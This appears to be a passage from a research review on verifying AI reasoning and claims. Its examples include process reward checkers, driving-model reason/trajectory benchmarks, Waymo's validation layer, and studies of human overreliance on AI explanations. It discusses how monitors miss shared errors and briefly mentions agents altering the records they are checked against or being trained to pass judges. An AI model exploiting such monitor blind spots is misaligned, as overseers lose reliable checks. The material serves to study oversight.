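| The same design with access to the agent's files and code | 39.8% |
| Full version, which also gives half marks for recoverable mistakes | 40.9% |

The mathematics model did worse than a simple vote. It gave low scores to useful exploration, such as guessing a column name and learning from the error message. It also missed silent errors. In one case an agent reported drawing a coloured zone around proposed roads on a map. The code ran without an error and saved a picture, so the model approved the step, but the zone was missing from the picture. The new checker can open the picture. Access to the files raised its score by less than a point, though, so most of its lead over the mathematics model came from something else, probably training on data analysis. When the researchers used the new checker to train an agent, rewarding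 steps as well as final answers worked better than rewarding final answers alone on two other sets of tasks.

Step rewards can also pull an agent away from its goal. *RSPO* (2026) notes that they speed up training but may conflict with the outcome reward. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the conflict is harmless if every action that maximises the total step reward also maximises the expected outcome. Giving a robot a point for every correct observation breaks this condition if the robot can earn more by looking around than by finishing its task. One remedy in the paper is potential-based shaping, which rewards progress and takes the reward back if the agent loses that progress. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) avoids the conflict by leaving the reward unchanged and using step scores only to decide which attempts to explore further.

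Some early findings have therefore held up better than others. Outcome feedback has worked well, as the 2022 comparison suggested. The large advantage that step checkers showed in 2023 did not carry over to agents whose work the checkers could not inspect. The best remaining reason to check steps is to catch mistakes that still lead to right answers, since scores for final answers barely reflect them.

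### A valid step from a false claim

The premises of a word problem are true because the problem gives them. A labeller doesn't need to find out whether the man in the problem really goes out three times a day, and can judge a step mainly by whether it follows from the earlier ones. But when a self-driving car reasons about the road, its premises may be false. Suppose a car moving at 12 metres per second writes that a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, that it needs 12 metres to stop, and that it can therefore keep its speed for another 1.5 seconds. A checker who reads only the text would approve this reasoning, because the conclusion follows from the premises. If the pedestrian is really 16 metres ahead, though, the car reaches her after 1.3 seconds, before it has begun to brake.

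Reasoning can also fail when it starts from a true claim, as in "The light is green, so the crosswalk is empty," where the conclusion does not follow. A supervisor needs to compare world-model claims with ground data and check whether each reasoning step follows. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) makes the related point that, without a known correct answer, a supervisor can judge reasoning only by its own logic and consistency.

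Checkers that score steps about pictures often miss false observations. *TIM-PRM* (2025) examined 57 steps that one such checker had misjudged, and 20 of them contained a false description of the picture. Rewarding correct final answers does not solve the problem. According to *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), it can reinforce plausible steps that rest on a misreading of the picture. That paper's method also tests the model with questions about the picture, and skips the update to its reasoning if it fails them.

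Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, separate the two checks. With each step of a solution, the model writes the fact in the picture that the step relies on, or declares that it relies on none. Another model, given only the picture and the question, lists the facts it finds there. A program then gives each of the $M$ stated facts a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1 and combines them, apart from a small correction for zeros, as

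$$r = (p_1\,p_2\cdots p_M)^{1/M}$$

If three facts score 1 and one scores 0.01, $r$ is 0.32, while an ordinary average would be 0.75. For steps that rely on the picture, the program multiplies the usual step score by a factor that falls towards zero when $r$ is low, so a fluent deduction about a hole that isn't in the drawing scores almost zero. But all the steps share one $r$, so a single misreading also lowers the scores of steps that rely on correctly read facts.

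On a benchmark of labelled steps, the complete system scored 67.5 out of 100. It scored 62.1 with an empty list of facts and 59.8 with a list whose facts the researchers had shuffled, so bad facts were worse than no facts. This matters because people who compared the unshuffled lists with the pictures found support for only 82% of the facts.

The method also depends on the model to declare what it relied on. In an audit of 1,305 steps that needed the picture, the models failed to declare that need in 77, or 5.9%. The rate was 10.6% for the smallest model and 1.2% for the largest. None of these models had been trained against the check, so the figures do not show what a model would omit if omissions raised its reward.

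*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) tests the stated observations another way, by giving them to a reasoner that cannot see the picture and rewarding them if the reasoner finds the right answer. This tests coverage as well as accuracy, since the reasoner could not choose correctly if the observations left out a turn arrow. But it can also penalise complete and true observations when the reasoner makes a mistake.

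### The arithmetic of ten claims

Suppose a plan rests on ten claims, each true 95% of the time, with errors that are independent of one another. The chance that all ten are true is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. If a checker catches and repairs 80% of the false claims and never raises a false alarm, the error rate per claim falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance rises to $0.99^{10}$, about 90%. In general, with $n$ claims, an error rate $e$ and a catch rate $d$, it is

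$$\big(1 - e\,(1-d)\big)^n$$

For all ten claims to be true 99% of the time, the checker would have to catch 98% of the errors. With 50 claims, a checker that catches 80% of errors leaves a 61% chance that all are true.

False alarms can undo the benefit. If the checker also replaces 5% of the true claims with false ones, each claim has a 94.25% chance of being true, and the chance that all ten are true is only 55%, lower than with no checker. The formula covers only the claims the model states. If one plan in ten omits something important, the 90% falls to 81%.

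The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. *Lost in Perception* (2026) describes how models that misidentify one element of a diagram then apply the wrong physics and calculate the wrong number. In the crosswalk example, a wrong distance also makes the prediction about stopping four metres short false. If each of ten claims is 95% reliable and nothing is known about how their errors are related, the chance that all ten are true is between 50%, if no two errors ever coincide, and 95%, if they always do. Errors that coincide make entirely correct lists more common, but when sun glare blinds the camera, all ten claims can be wrong at once and still be consistent with each other.

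Errors that the model shares with its checker are more damaging. Suppose half of the model's errors come from glare, and the checker uses the same camera and misses all of those. It still catches 80% of the rest, so its overall catch rate is 40%. The chance that all ten claims are true then drops from 90% to $0.97^{10}$, about 74%, even if the errors in different claims remain independent. A catch rate measured in clear weather would not reveal this. A laser sensor might be a better source of ground data than the camera, even if it is less accurate on an ordinary day, because glare does not affect it in the same way.

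Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as each probability assumes that all earlier steps were correct. Their labels stopped at the first mistake, so the reward model learned roughly this kind of probability. Accuracy figures for claims about a scene usually come from testing each claim separately, so multiplying them is much riskier.

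### Judgements that do not divide

An experienced driver may see at a glance that someone at the kerb is about to step out. The driver judges this from posture, gaze and pace together, and correct answers to separate questions such as "is she facing the road?" may not capture that judgement. If much of driving is like this, a decision assembled from sub-answers will be worse than one a single network makes from the whole image.

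The history of AI supports this objection, as Stuhlmüller and Byun concede. Vision and language research began with structured systems, but end-to-end networks replaced them because the networks worked much better. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw a smaller version of the difficulty when their model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without the missing context, then asked them again without fixing them. Ought (2018) had designed its experiments with people to test whether decomposition works. Participants with full background information answered the sub-questions that would reveal least about this, and left the more uncertain ones to people with limited information.

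One reply is to allow more context, though this weakens the protection against hints. Structure also does not always reduce performance. The eye-scan system with a tissue map performed as well as its end-to-end rival. But the best reply is that a claim can be checked even if the computation behind it cannot be divided into steps. "She is about to step out" can come from a single network whose computation nobody can break down, and two seconds of video will show whether it was right. Over thousands of such scenes, an engineer can measure how reliable these judgements are. Checking claims therefore requires less than factored cognition does, because it needs ground data but not a readable derivation.

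A commenter on Ought's essay raised a different objection, that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent specifying outcomes than improving complicated processes. In driving, outcomes such as collisions are easy to specify, but they are rare and are observed too late to protect the pedestrian. Near misses are more frequent, and a claim about the distance to a pedestrian can be found wrong even on a trip with no collision or near miss.

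The final weighing of risks is harder to reduce to checkable claims. If a lorry is close behind and the pedestrian will probably wait, braking hard protects her but endangers the people in the car. Sub-questions can cover the distance to the lorry and the chance that she steps out, but camera and map data can't determine how much risk to the people in the car is justified to reduce the risk to her.

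## Who checks the claims, and how well?

Data can show how far back the lorry is and whether the pedestrian steps out, but every source of that data has its own errors.

Human labels cover the widest range of claims, because a person watching a video can judge both whether a light is red and whether another driver is giving way. But people disagree, especially about hazardous or unusual scenes, where correct labels matter most. In *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), two people judged whether a driving model's written reasons were reliable. They agreed on 9 of 10 cases from ordinary scenes but only 13 of 19 from hazardous or unusual ones.

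A laser scanner can check the distances that a camera-only car reports, even in glare, but it cannot read the colour of a traffic light. Thick fog degrades both instruments, so their errors are not fully independent.

A simulator's record is exact, but it may not include the fact that a claim is about. AlpaSim, which Yu and colleagues used, rebuilds street scenes from recordings of real drives. It doesn't expose the state of the traffic lights, so an automatic checker cannot use it to check the claim "the light is red". Its images also become distorted when the simulated car strays from the recorded route.

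Checking a prediction against what happens later takes little effort and works in many cases. Two seconds of video, for example, show whether the pedestrian kept walking. However, the check comes after the car has acted, and it shows only what followed the action the car chose. An agent with access to the record might also alter it.

### Scoring a probability

A car that gives an 80% chance that a pedestrian will keep walking is not wrong if she stops. To judge such predictions, a checker has to score many of them together. The Brier score does this by averaging the squared gap between each stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

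$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose that eight of ten pedestrians keep walking.

| What the car predicted | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0.25 |
| 100% for all ten | 0.20 |
| 80% for all ten | 0.16 |
| 95% for seven who all kept walking, 40% for three of whom one did | 0.07 |

Exaggerating makes the car's expected score worse. If the true chance is $q$ and the car states $p$, its expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest, and therefore best, when $p = q$. The last row has the best score because the car also distinguished the pedestrians who would probably stop from the rest.

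Rare events make a good score easy to get, as they do with average accuracy. If one pedestrian in a thousand steps into the road, a car that always predicts a 0% chance of this scores 0.001, where 0 is perfect. A fairer test compares the car with a forecaster who always predicts the average rate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) reports a score of 0.174 for GPT-5-mini's confidence in its own answers, after adjusting that confidence to match the model's past accuracy. Lower scores are better. The model got about 69% of the questions right, so stating 69% confidence every time would have scored about 0.21. By this rough comparison, the model's confidence helped only a little in telling right answers from wrong ones.

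### Predictions about actions not taken

If the car predicts that braking will fail and swerves instead, we can learn by waiting how the swerve turned out, but not whether braking would have failed. This can make the car's predictions look more accurate than they are, because they determine which predictions can be tested this way.

Suppose a car meets 100 obstacles. In 80 cases it predicts that braking will stop it in time, brakes, and is right 76 times. In the other 20 it predicts that braking will fail, and swerves. If half of these 20 predictions are wrong, the car is right in 86 of the 100 cases, but its measured accuracy is 95%, because the log only shows the result of braking in the 80 cases where it braked. Another million kilometres of driving would not expose the wrong predictions, because the car never brakes when it predicts that braking will fail.

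On a test track, engineers can override the car and make it brake in randomly chosen cases, but only where a failure would hurt nobody. They can also rerun the same situation in a simulator, though the results are limited by the simulator's accuracy.

A third option is to check the parts of the prediction that don't depend on the choice. If the tyres gave the car a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared during the swerve, they could have slowed it at least roughly that quickly under braking. From 12 metres per second, the car could have stopped in about $12^2/(2 \times 5) = 14.4$ metres. If the obstacle was 16 metres away, the prediction that braking would fail was probably wrong.

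### A benchmark of reasons and trajectories

Yu and colleagues tested how far one can check a driving model's trajectories against its written reasons. Their benchmark, DriveAlignBench, has 150 pairs from Alpamayo 1.5, each with a written reason and the 6.4-second trajectory that came with it.

People first judged the reasons without looking at the trajectories. They counted a reason as reliable if the camera images supported its claims about the scene, the proposed manoeuvre was safe, and the claims plausibly justified the manoeuvre. Fifty of the 150 reasons failed. Of these, 43 misdescribed the scene, 7 proposed something unsafe and 6 were incoherent, and some failed in two ways. One of the reasons was to keep distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane.

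The model gave reliable reasons more often for routine driving that the cameras show directly. Its reasons were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another car, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. The researchers chose the pairs for variety, so a third is not the rate of unreliable reasons to expect on an ordinary drive.

They then compared the 100 reliable reasons with the trajectories. In 26 pairs, the car's planned path did not carry out the manoeuvre in the text. For example, the path kept the car in its lane when the text gave a reason for changing lanes.

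### Why coordinates mislead a checker

People can see such a mismatch on a map, but an automatic checker usually receives the trajectory as a list of positions measured from the car's starting point and initial heading. On a bend, a car that stays in the middle of its lane moves sideways in these coordinates, as if it were changing lanes.

In one pair, a checker working from coordinates wrongly flagged a contradiction. The reason was to nudge left because a trash bin stuck out into the lane, and the car did move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the lane curved right, so the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading.

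Yu and colleagues therefore gave the checker each point's distance from the centre of the lane, which they calculated from a detailed map. Four models took turns as the judge that compares the text with these numbers. The results use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are real mismatches, with recall $R$, the share of real mismatches that raise an alarm:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

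With lane positions, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 25 of the 100 pairs and caught 21 of the 26 mismatches. Its precision was 0.84, its recall 0.81 and its F1 score 0.82. A checker that flagged every pair would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.26, giving an F1 score of 0.41.

| Judge | F1, coordinates only | F1, with lane positions | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 28 → 16 |
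| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 16 → 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 15 → 4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 28 → 22 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Qwen, a small four-billion-parameter model, did better with lane positions than Opus did without them, so the choice of evidence mattered more here than the strength of the judge. The researchers also adapted the judges' instructions and worked examples to the new evidence, which may account for part of the gain. A simpler checker, which translated text and trajectory into fixed labels and compared them, scored 0.38, lower than the score from flagging everything.

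Some of the remaining errors come from reading the text too literally. Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car, though almost stationary, was still moving at a few centimetres per second. Other errors come from missing evidence. No judge received the position of the car ahead, so each had to assess "keep distance" from speed alone. Alpamayo had not been trained against these judges, so the scores do not show how well the judges would perform on a model trained to pass their checks.

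### What a perfect checker would miss

People also labelled whether each trajectory would be dangerous if the car followed it.

| Reason | Trajectory | Pairs | Unsafe trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Matches the reason | 74 | 2 (3%) |
| Reliable | Does not match | 26 | 7 (27%) |
| Unreliable | Matching or not | 50 | 8 (16%) |

A mismatch is therefore a useful warning. But even a checker that caught every mismatch among the trajectories with reliable reasons would miss 2 of the 9 unsafe ones, and 19 of its 26 alarms would be for safe ones. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories with reliable reasons, which the researchers picked from hazardous scenes, 5 matched their reasons, so the checker would miss those too. The numbers are small, but such misses are possible because the checker tests whether a trajectory matches its stated reason, not whether it is safe. If the reason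 is to slow down for a red light, a car that slows too gently to stop in time still matches it.

The eight unsafe trajectories with unreliable reasons are a larger gap. With these included, perfect detection of mismatches among the reliable reasons would find 7 of the 17 unsafe trajectories. An engineer who also rejected every plan with an unreliable reason would catch 15 of the 17, but would have to reject 76 of the 150 plans. The study also has no automatic test of reliability, because people judged it by hand.

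The real checkers came close to the limit on reliable reasons. With lane positions, each of the four judges flagged all seven unsafe mismatches and 18 to 38 of the 91 safe trajectories. Two simple safety monitors that ignored the text flagged at most four of the nine unsafe trajectories, though more advanced ones might do better. When the checkers raised an alarm only for the clearest contradictions, 77% to 88% of alarms were correct, but they caught only 27% to 42% of mismatches.

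### When an explanation helps a person

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall.

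The same form of explanation can let a reader check one claim but not another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia can confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to pan the film.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies of whether people given AI advice and explanations did better than both people alone and the AI system alone. They did in all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24, and in those three the advice worked as well without the explanation. The list is better as an illustration of their theory than as a test of it, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already public.

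They also argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. A route through a maze is good evidence even if the system found the exit some other way. The same is true of a car's claim about a pedestrian. However, an engineer who wants to predict what the car will do in the next scene still needs to know whether it acts on its claims.

Explanations cannot remove every limit on verification. A drawn route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route may exist. Fok and Weld expect that people would need the routes to all three exits to check a system's claim that one of them is the nearest. Similarly, checking a car's claim that swerving is safer than braking requires a prediction for each action. Where chance affects the outcome, as when a judge estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, even a good answer may turn out wrong.

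### The cost of checking

People often accept an AI system's wrong answers, which researchers call overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat this as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system gave the right exit about 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

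Drawing the route reduced overreliance only on the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, because following a line there took far less work than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow, and people who received them accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

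These results explain why many earlier explanations failed, since reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. But every wrong route in the experiment contained a visible error, so it did not test coherent reasons based on a misread image, which have no visible error.

### What newer studies found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 support the idea that people check claims better when they get the underlying evidence in a convenient form. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 people solutions to school maths problems. Participants judged 73.5% of solutions correctly when the steps were in plain writing, and 85.6% when the same steps were drawn as a diagram they could move through. They were also faster with the diagram. However, 90% of the solutions contained a planted error,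 so the experiment shows little about how often people would reject correct ones.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that lets people hover over a number in its answer to see the steps that produced it. In one experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate with these links than with no explanation. In another, people with the links rated incorrect claims as less accurate than did people who had the program code or no explanation.

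Explanations that argue for an answer work less well. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that a model had extracted from news articles, about 30% of which were wrong. People given the three most relevant paragraphs worked faster than people given the whole article and were similarly accurate. People given a model's justification were also fast but caught fewer errors.

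*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared showing people an AI fact-checker's evidence with also showing them its reasoning and verdict. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. On 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence, search results and quotations improved people's accuracy when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. After participants had practised, quotations no longer helped, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy.

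*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was dangerous. One kind of help offered three possible answers with short arguments. Another split the question into subtasks, as in factored cognition, and filled in the answers the model was confident about. The study compared groups but did not establish that the help caused the differences. Xu and colleagues had tried similar methods on questions where the model was unsure. *HoT* (2025) tested highlighted chain of thought (HoT) on 63 students. This method colours the facts in a model's reasoning to match the same facts in the question.

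The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people who did not have that help.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5, not significant |
| Two likely answers with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |
| Three likely answers with explanations (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
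| Question divided into subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |
| Matching facts highlighted (*HoT*) | +5.7 | −17.4 |

All five helped people accept right answers, but none clearly helped them catch wrong ones. The subtasks raise a concern about factored cognition because, on one set of questions about cultural facts, the model had already answered 96% of them, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own.

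Effort alone does not easily explain the highlighting result. Highlighting cut the average time per answer from 62 to 47 seconds, yet students accepted more wrong answers. Fok and Weld's theory fits better, because the colours show where a number came from but not whether the model used it correctly. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which explanations did not increase overreliance, and people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

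People who review a car's claims should therefore see each claim with the matching camera frame or laser reading, and preferably without an argument for believing it. Testers should plant false claims and count how many the reviewers catch, because overall accuracy can rise even when reviewers miss more false claims. Suppose that 95% of a car's claims are true and reviewers behave like the students in the highlighting experiment. Highlights would raise their overall accuracy from about 78% to 83%, but would also raise the share of false claims they miss from 28% to 45%.

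## Can checked claims stop a bad action in time?

A claim used to test an action doesn't need to be faithful, meaning that it doesn't need to have influenced the action. Suppose a driving model lists a pedestrian 16 metres ahead and plans to keep going at 12 metres per second. A separate program can compare the planned trajectory with the pedestrian's position, calculate that the car would reach her in 1.3 seconds, and make the car brake. The calculation would be the same if the model had picked its trajectory at random. Faithfulness is necessary when a claim is meant to explain an action, because an engineer can't learn why the car braked from a claim that had no influence on the braking, even if the claim is true.

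To help stop a bad action, the claims only need to be accurate and include everything that matters to the action. A checker can therefore use a driving model's accurate list of objects even if the model's driving does not depend on its written reasons.

The check also has to finish in time. On a dry road the car needs 12 of the 16 metres to stop, so it must start braking within four metres, which it covers in a third of a second. If the checker takes half a second, even a correct prediction comes too late to prevent the accident. The car also needs a fallback, such as braking in its lane, because rejecting a trajectory leaves it without a plan.

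### When the planner and the checker miss the same thing

Now suppose low sun hides the pedestrian from the camera. The planner drives on because the crosswalk looks empty, and the list of objects omits her for the same reason. The checker approves the trajectory because it hits nothing on the list. Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for the claims, which have to be right in the scenes where the plan is wrong. The example does not refute the argument, since the list failed to cover what mattered.

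Faithful claims can make the problem worse. In a strict concept bottleneck, the plan depends only on the claims, so if the model wrongly claims that the crosswalk is empty, it produces a trajectory that fits that claim. A checker that relies on the same claim will approve that trajectory. The claim will help investigators explain any resulting accident, but it could not have prevented it. A second source of claims, such as a laser scanner, might have revealed the error in time.

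### Objects, maps and forecasts beside the trajectory

Several driving systems output claims about the scene along with the car's planned path. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such system, UniAD. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a conceptual turning point. UniAD uses six camera views to compute a grid of features that represents the surroundings from above. Four modules then find and track road users, draw lanes and crossings, forecast each road user's path, and predict which parts of the grid will be occupied over the next two seconds. A planner then outputs the car's own path for the next three seconds.

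People can inspect all these outputs, but the modules communicate mainly through embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. Hu and colleagues compared this arrangement with simpler ones:

| Design | Average distance from the human driver's path | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All outputs computed separately from shared features | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
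| Tracking, map and path forecasts feed the planner | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| Occupancy forecasts as well | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

The planner improved when the modules that produced the claims also fed into it, but producing claims beside the trajectory did not improve planning by itself. These collisions were not real. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that the researchers tested UniAD only on recordings, where other road users cannot react to the planned path.

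UniAD also uses its occupancy forecast to correct the plan before the car follows it. If the planner proposes the path $\hat\tau$, a numerical search looks for the path $\tau$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\lVert \tau - \hat\tau \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t D(\tau_t, O_t)$$

The first term keeps the new path close to the proposal. The penalty $D$ grows when the car's position at time $t$ is near a part of the grid that the forecast $O_t$ marks as occupied, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the two terms. In a separate comparison, this step cut the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53% and moved the paths about seven centimetres further from the human driver's. The correction works regardless of why the planner made its first proposal. However, the forecast comes from the same camera features as the plan, so it cannot include an object that is missing from those features.

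The object list can also leave out information that the planner uses. In one pair of frames, UniAD's tracker at first missed a car approaching a junction at high speed, and it missed a stationary car in both frames. Hu and colleagues found that the planner still gave high attention weights to both cars' locations. They see this as a strength, because the planner can recover from the tracker's mistakes. But a checker with only the object list would have approved a path through either car while the tracker was missing it.

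Such omissions were common. UniAD's camera-only tracker found only 47% of the labelled road users. Its forecasts had an average error of 0.71 metres, but that figure covers only the vehicles the tracker found and uses the best of six forecasts for each. Hu and colleagues report that most failures came in unusual situations that affected every module at once, such as when a large white trailer filled the road.

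Developers still have a reason to combine perception and planning. In *UniTeD* (2026), doing so in one framework raised a driving score by 2.8 points compared with keeping them separate. However, the claims and the plan are then likely to share more of their errors.

### Waymo's separate validation layer

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tried a more unified design in research. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) described a single model, built on a large language model, that turned camera images into trajectories, objects and road elements, all written as text. But Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told the newsletter Understanding AI that such a design is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

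Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the company's current architecture. One component quickly combines camera, laser and radar data. Another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Waymo trains the three components together and connects them with learned embeddings. The system also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements in a structured form that programs can check, and a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory.

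The embeddings can carry information that the structured outputs omit. Dolgov thinks this is necessary because nobody can list a set of variables that is sufficient for driving well. For example, an embedding might encode the position of a pedestrian's head and arms, while the structured output gives only her location and speed. If her posture shows that she is about to step out, the planner may slow down for a reason that the checker cannot find in the structured output. It is more dangerous if the planner fails to react to her posture. A checker with only the structured output would then approve the trajectory, because that output describes someone standing still on the pavement.

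Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but according to the December account, the third component generates "signals for trajectory validation", so at least some of the layer's evidence seems to come from the network it checks. The laser and radar sensors make it less likely that glare alone will defeat both the network and the layer, but a training error in the shared network still could. Waymo reports more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. That record reflects the whole system, including its sensors and maps, so it does not show how many crashes the layer prevented.

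### The dispute over end-to-end driving

In August 2026, Waymo argued in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* against systems that go straight from pixels to steering commands. It warned that people cannot easily tell how such a network reaches its decisions. Waymo described its own validation layer as a "hard backstop" that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. That layer is also an AI system, so it can make mistakes. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at scale.

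Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators and rivals to adopt favour a company with years of testing and driving data. Axios also writes that Waymo's experience gives its argument weight but does not settle the debate.

*A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by the blogger qwagrox, reproduces a post in which Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, makes the opposing case. He writes that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. He also argues that nobody has a good definition of what perception should pass to planning, so it is better to train the whole network at once. In his example, a car must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane to avoid it. Going around the puddle is better because the driver can see far enough to know that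 nobody is coming.

Elluswamy's puddle example is a fair objection to a validation layer with crude rules. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would reject the better plan. A rule that allows entry when the lane is clear for long enough would accept the plan, but the checker would then need an accurate claim about how far the car can see. The example shows that good rules are hard to write, but it doesn't show that an unchecked network is safe.

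The companies' designs also differ less than the argument suggests. Understanding AI quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that developers can keep separate modules and still train them end to end, as Waymo does. Axios groups Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, with Tesla and Wayve. But Waabi's *Redefining safety* calls the company's end-to-end trained system "fully interpretable", without explaining how. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Waabi also rejected "black box" driving AI as unverifiable. Wayve promotes a single network, but its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

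It therefore matters more whether a separate program can reject a system's trajectories, and on what evidence, than whether the system is end to end. A company could measure the value of such a program by running one planner on the same simulated scenes with and without it, then counting the crashes it prevents and the unnecessary stops it causes. None of these companies' statements includes that comparison.

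### Keeping guesses out of the evidence for a plan

Language-model agents face a similar problem when they fill gaps in their knowledge with guesses and then plan as if the guesses were facts. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a method that keeps verified facts, which come from the agent's observations, separate from beliefs, which a model predicts. The agent may use beliefs to discard plans, but only verified facts can justify carrying one out.

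Suppose the agent has to cool an apple and put it in the microwave, but does not know where the apple is or whether the microwave is open. The method works in five steps:

1. A language model drafts several plans and lists the facts that each one requires.
2. For a fact that is still unknown, a predictive model gives a score $\mu$ between 0 and 1 for whether it is true, and a separate measure of uncertainty $\sigma$. The model receives only verified facts, so that one guess cannot support the next.
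3. If $\mu$ is close to 0.5 or $\sigma$ is above a threshold, the agent goes and looks, for example by opening the fridge. It records what it finds as verified.
4. Otherwise, the agent rounds $\mu$ to yes or no, records the result as a belief, and discards the plans that conflict with it.
5. When no required fact is left to examine, or the agent has used up its allowance of checks, a verifier tests the best remaining plan. It approves the plan only if verified facts, or conclusions that follow from them, cover every requirement and the planned steps reach the goal.

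Qu proves a simple guarantee for approved plans. Let $Q$ be the set of facts that the agent verified after the start, and let $\varepsilon_p$ be the largest probability that its check of fact $p$ gave the wrong result. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the plan can be carried out}) \ge 1 - \sum_{p \in Q} \varepsilon_p$$

With five such facts, each wrong at most 1% of the time, the plan will work at least 95% of the time, even if the errors are not independent. The proof assumes that the agent's first observations are correct and that the verifier's rules are sound. False beliefs do not affect the bound, but they can still make the agent discard the only plan that would have worked.

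Predictions also save less checking than one might expect. The published algorithm never looks up a fact it has already predicted. If the best remaining plan requires that fact, the verifier will reject the plan, and the agent will have to replan, unless another check happened to reveal the fact or the agent can derive it.

On ALFWorld, a simulated household, the method averaged 98.7% success across six types of task, compared with 98.3% for WALL-E 2.0, the best earlier agent. There were 134 tasks in total, so the difference is about half a task. On new tasks in ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple experiments, the method scored 58.6, compared with 54.8 for the best earlier agent.

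Removing parts of the system is more informative. Without the verifier, the failure rate on ALFWorld rose from 2% to 9%. It was 4% when the agent kept the verifier but stopped using uncertainty to decide when to look. Separating facts from guesses seems to help, but most of the benefit comes from the final check. The high success rates also depend on learning from earlier failures. Success was 88% in the first round and reached about 98% only after three or four rounds. Qu does not report how many checks the agents made, so the experiments do not show how much effort the predictions saved.

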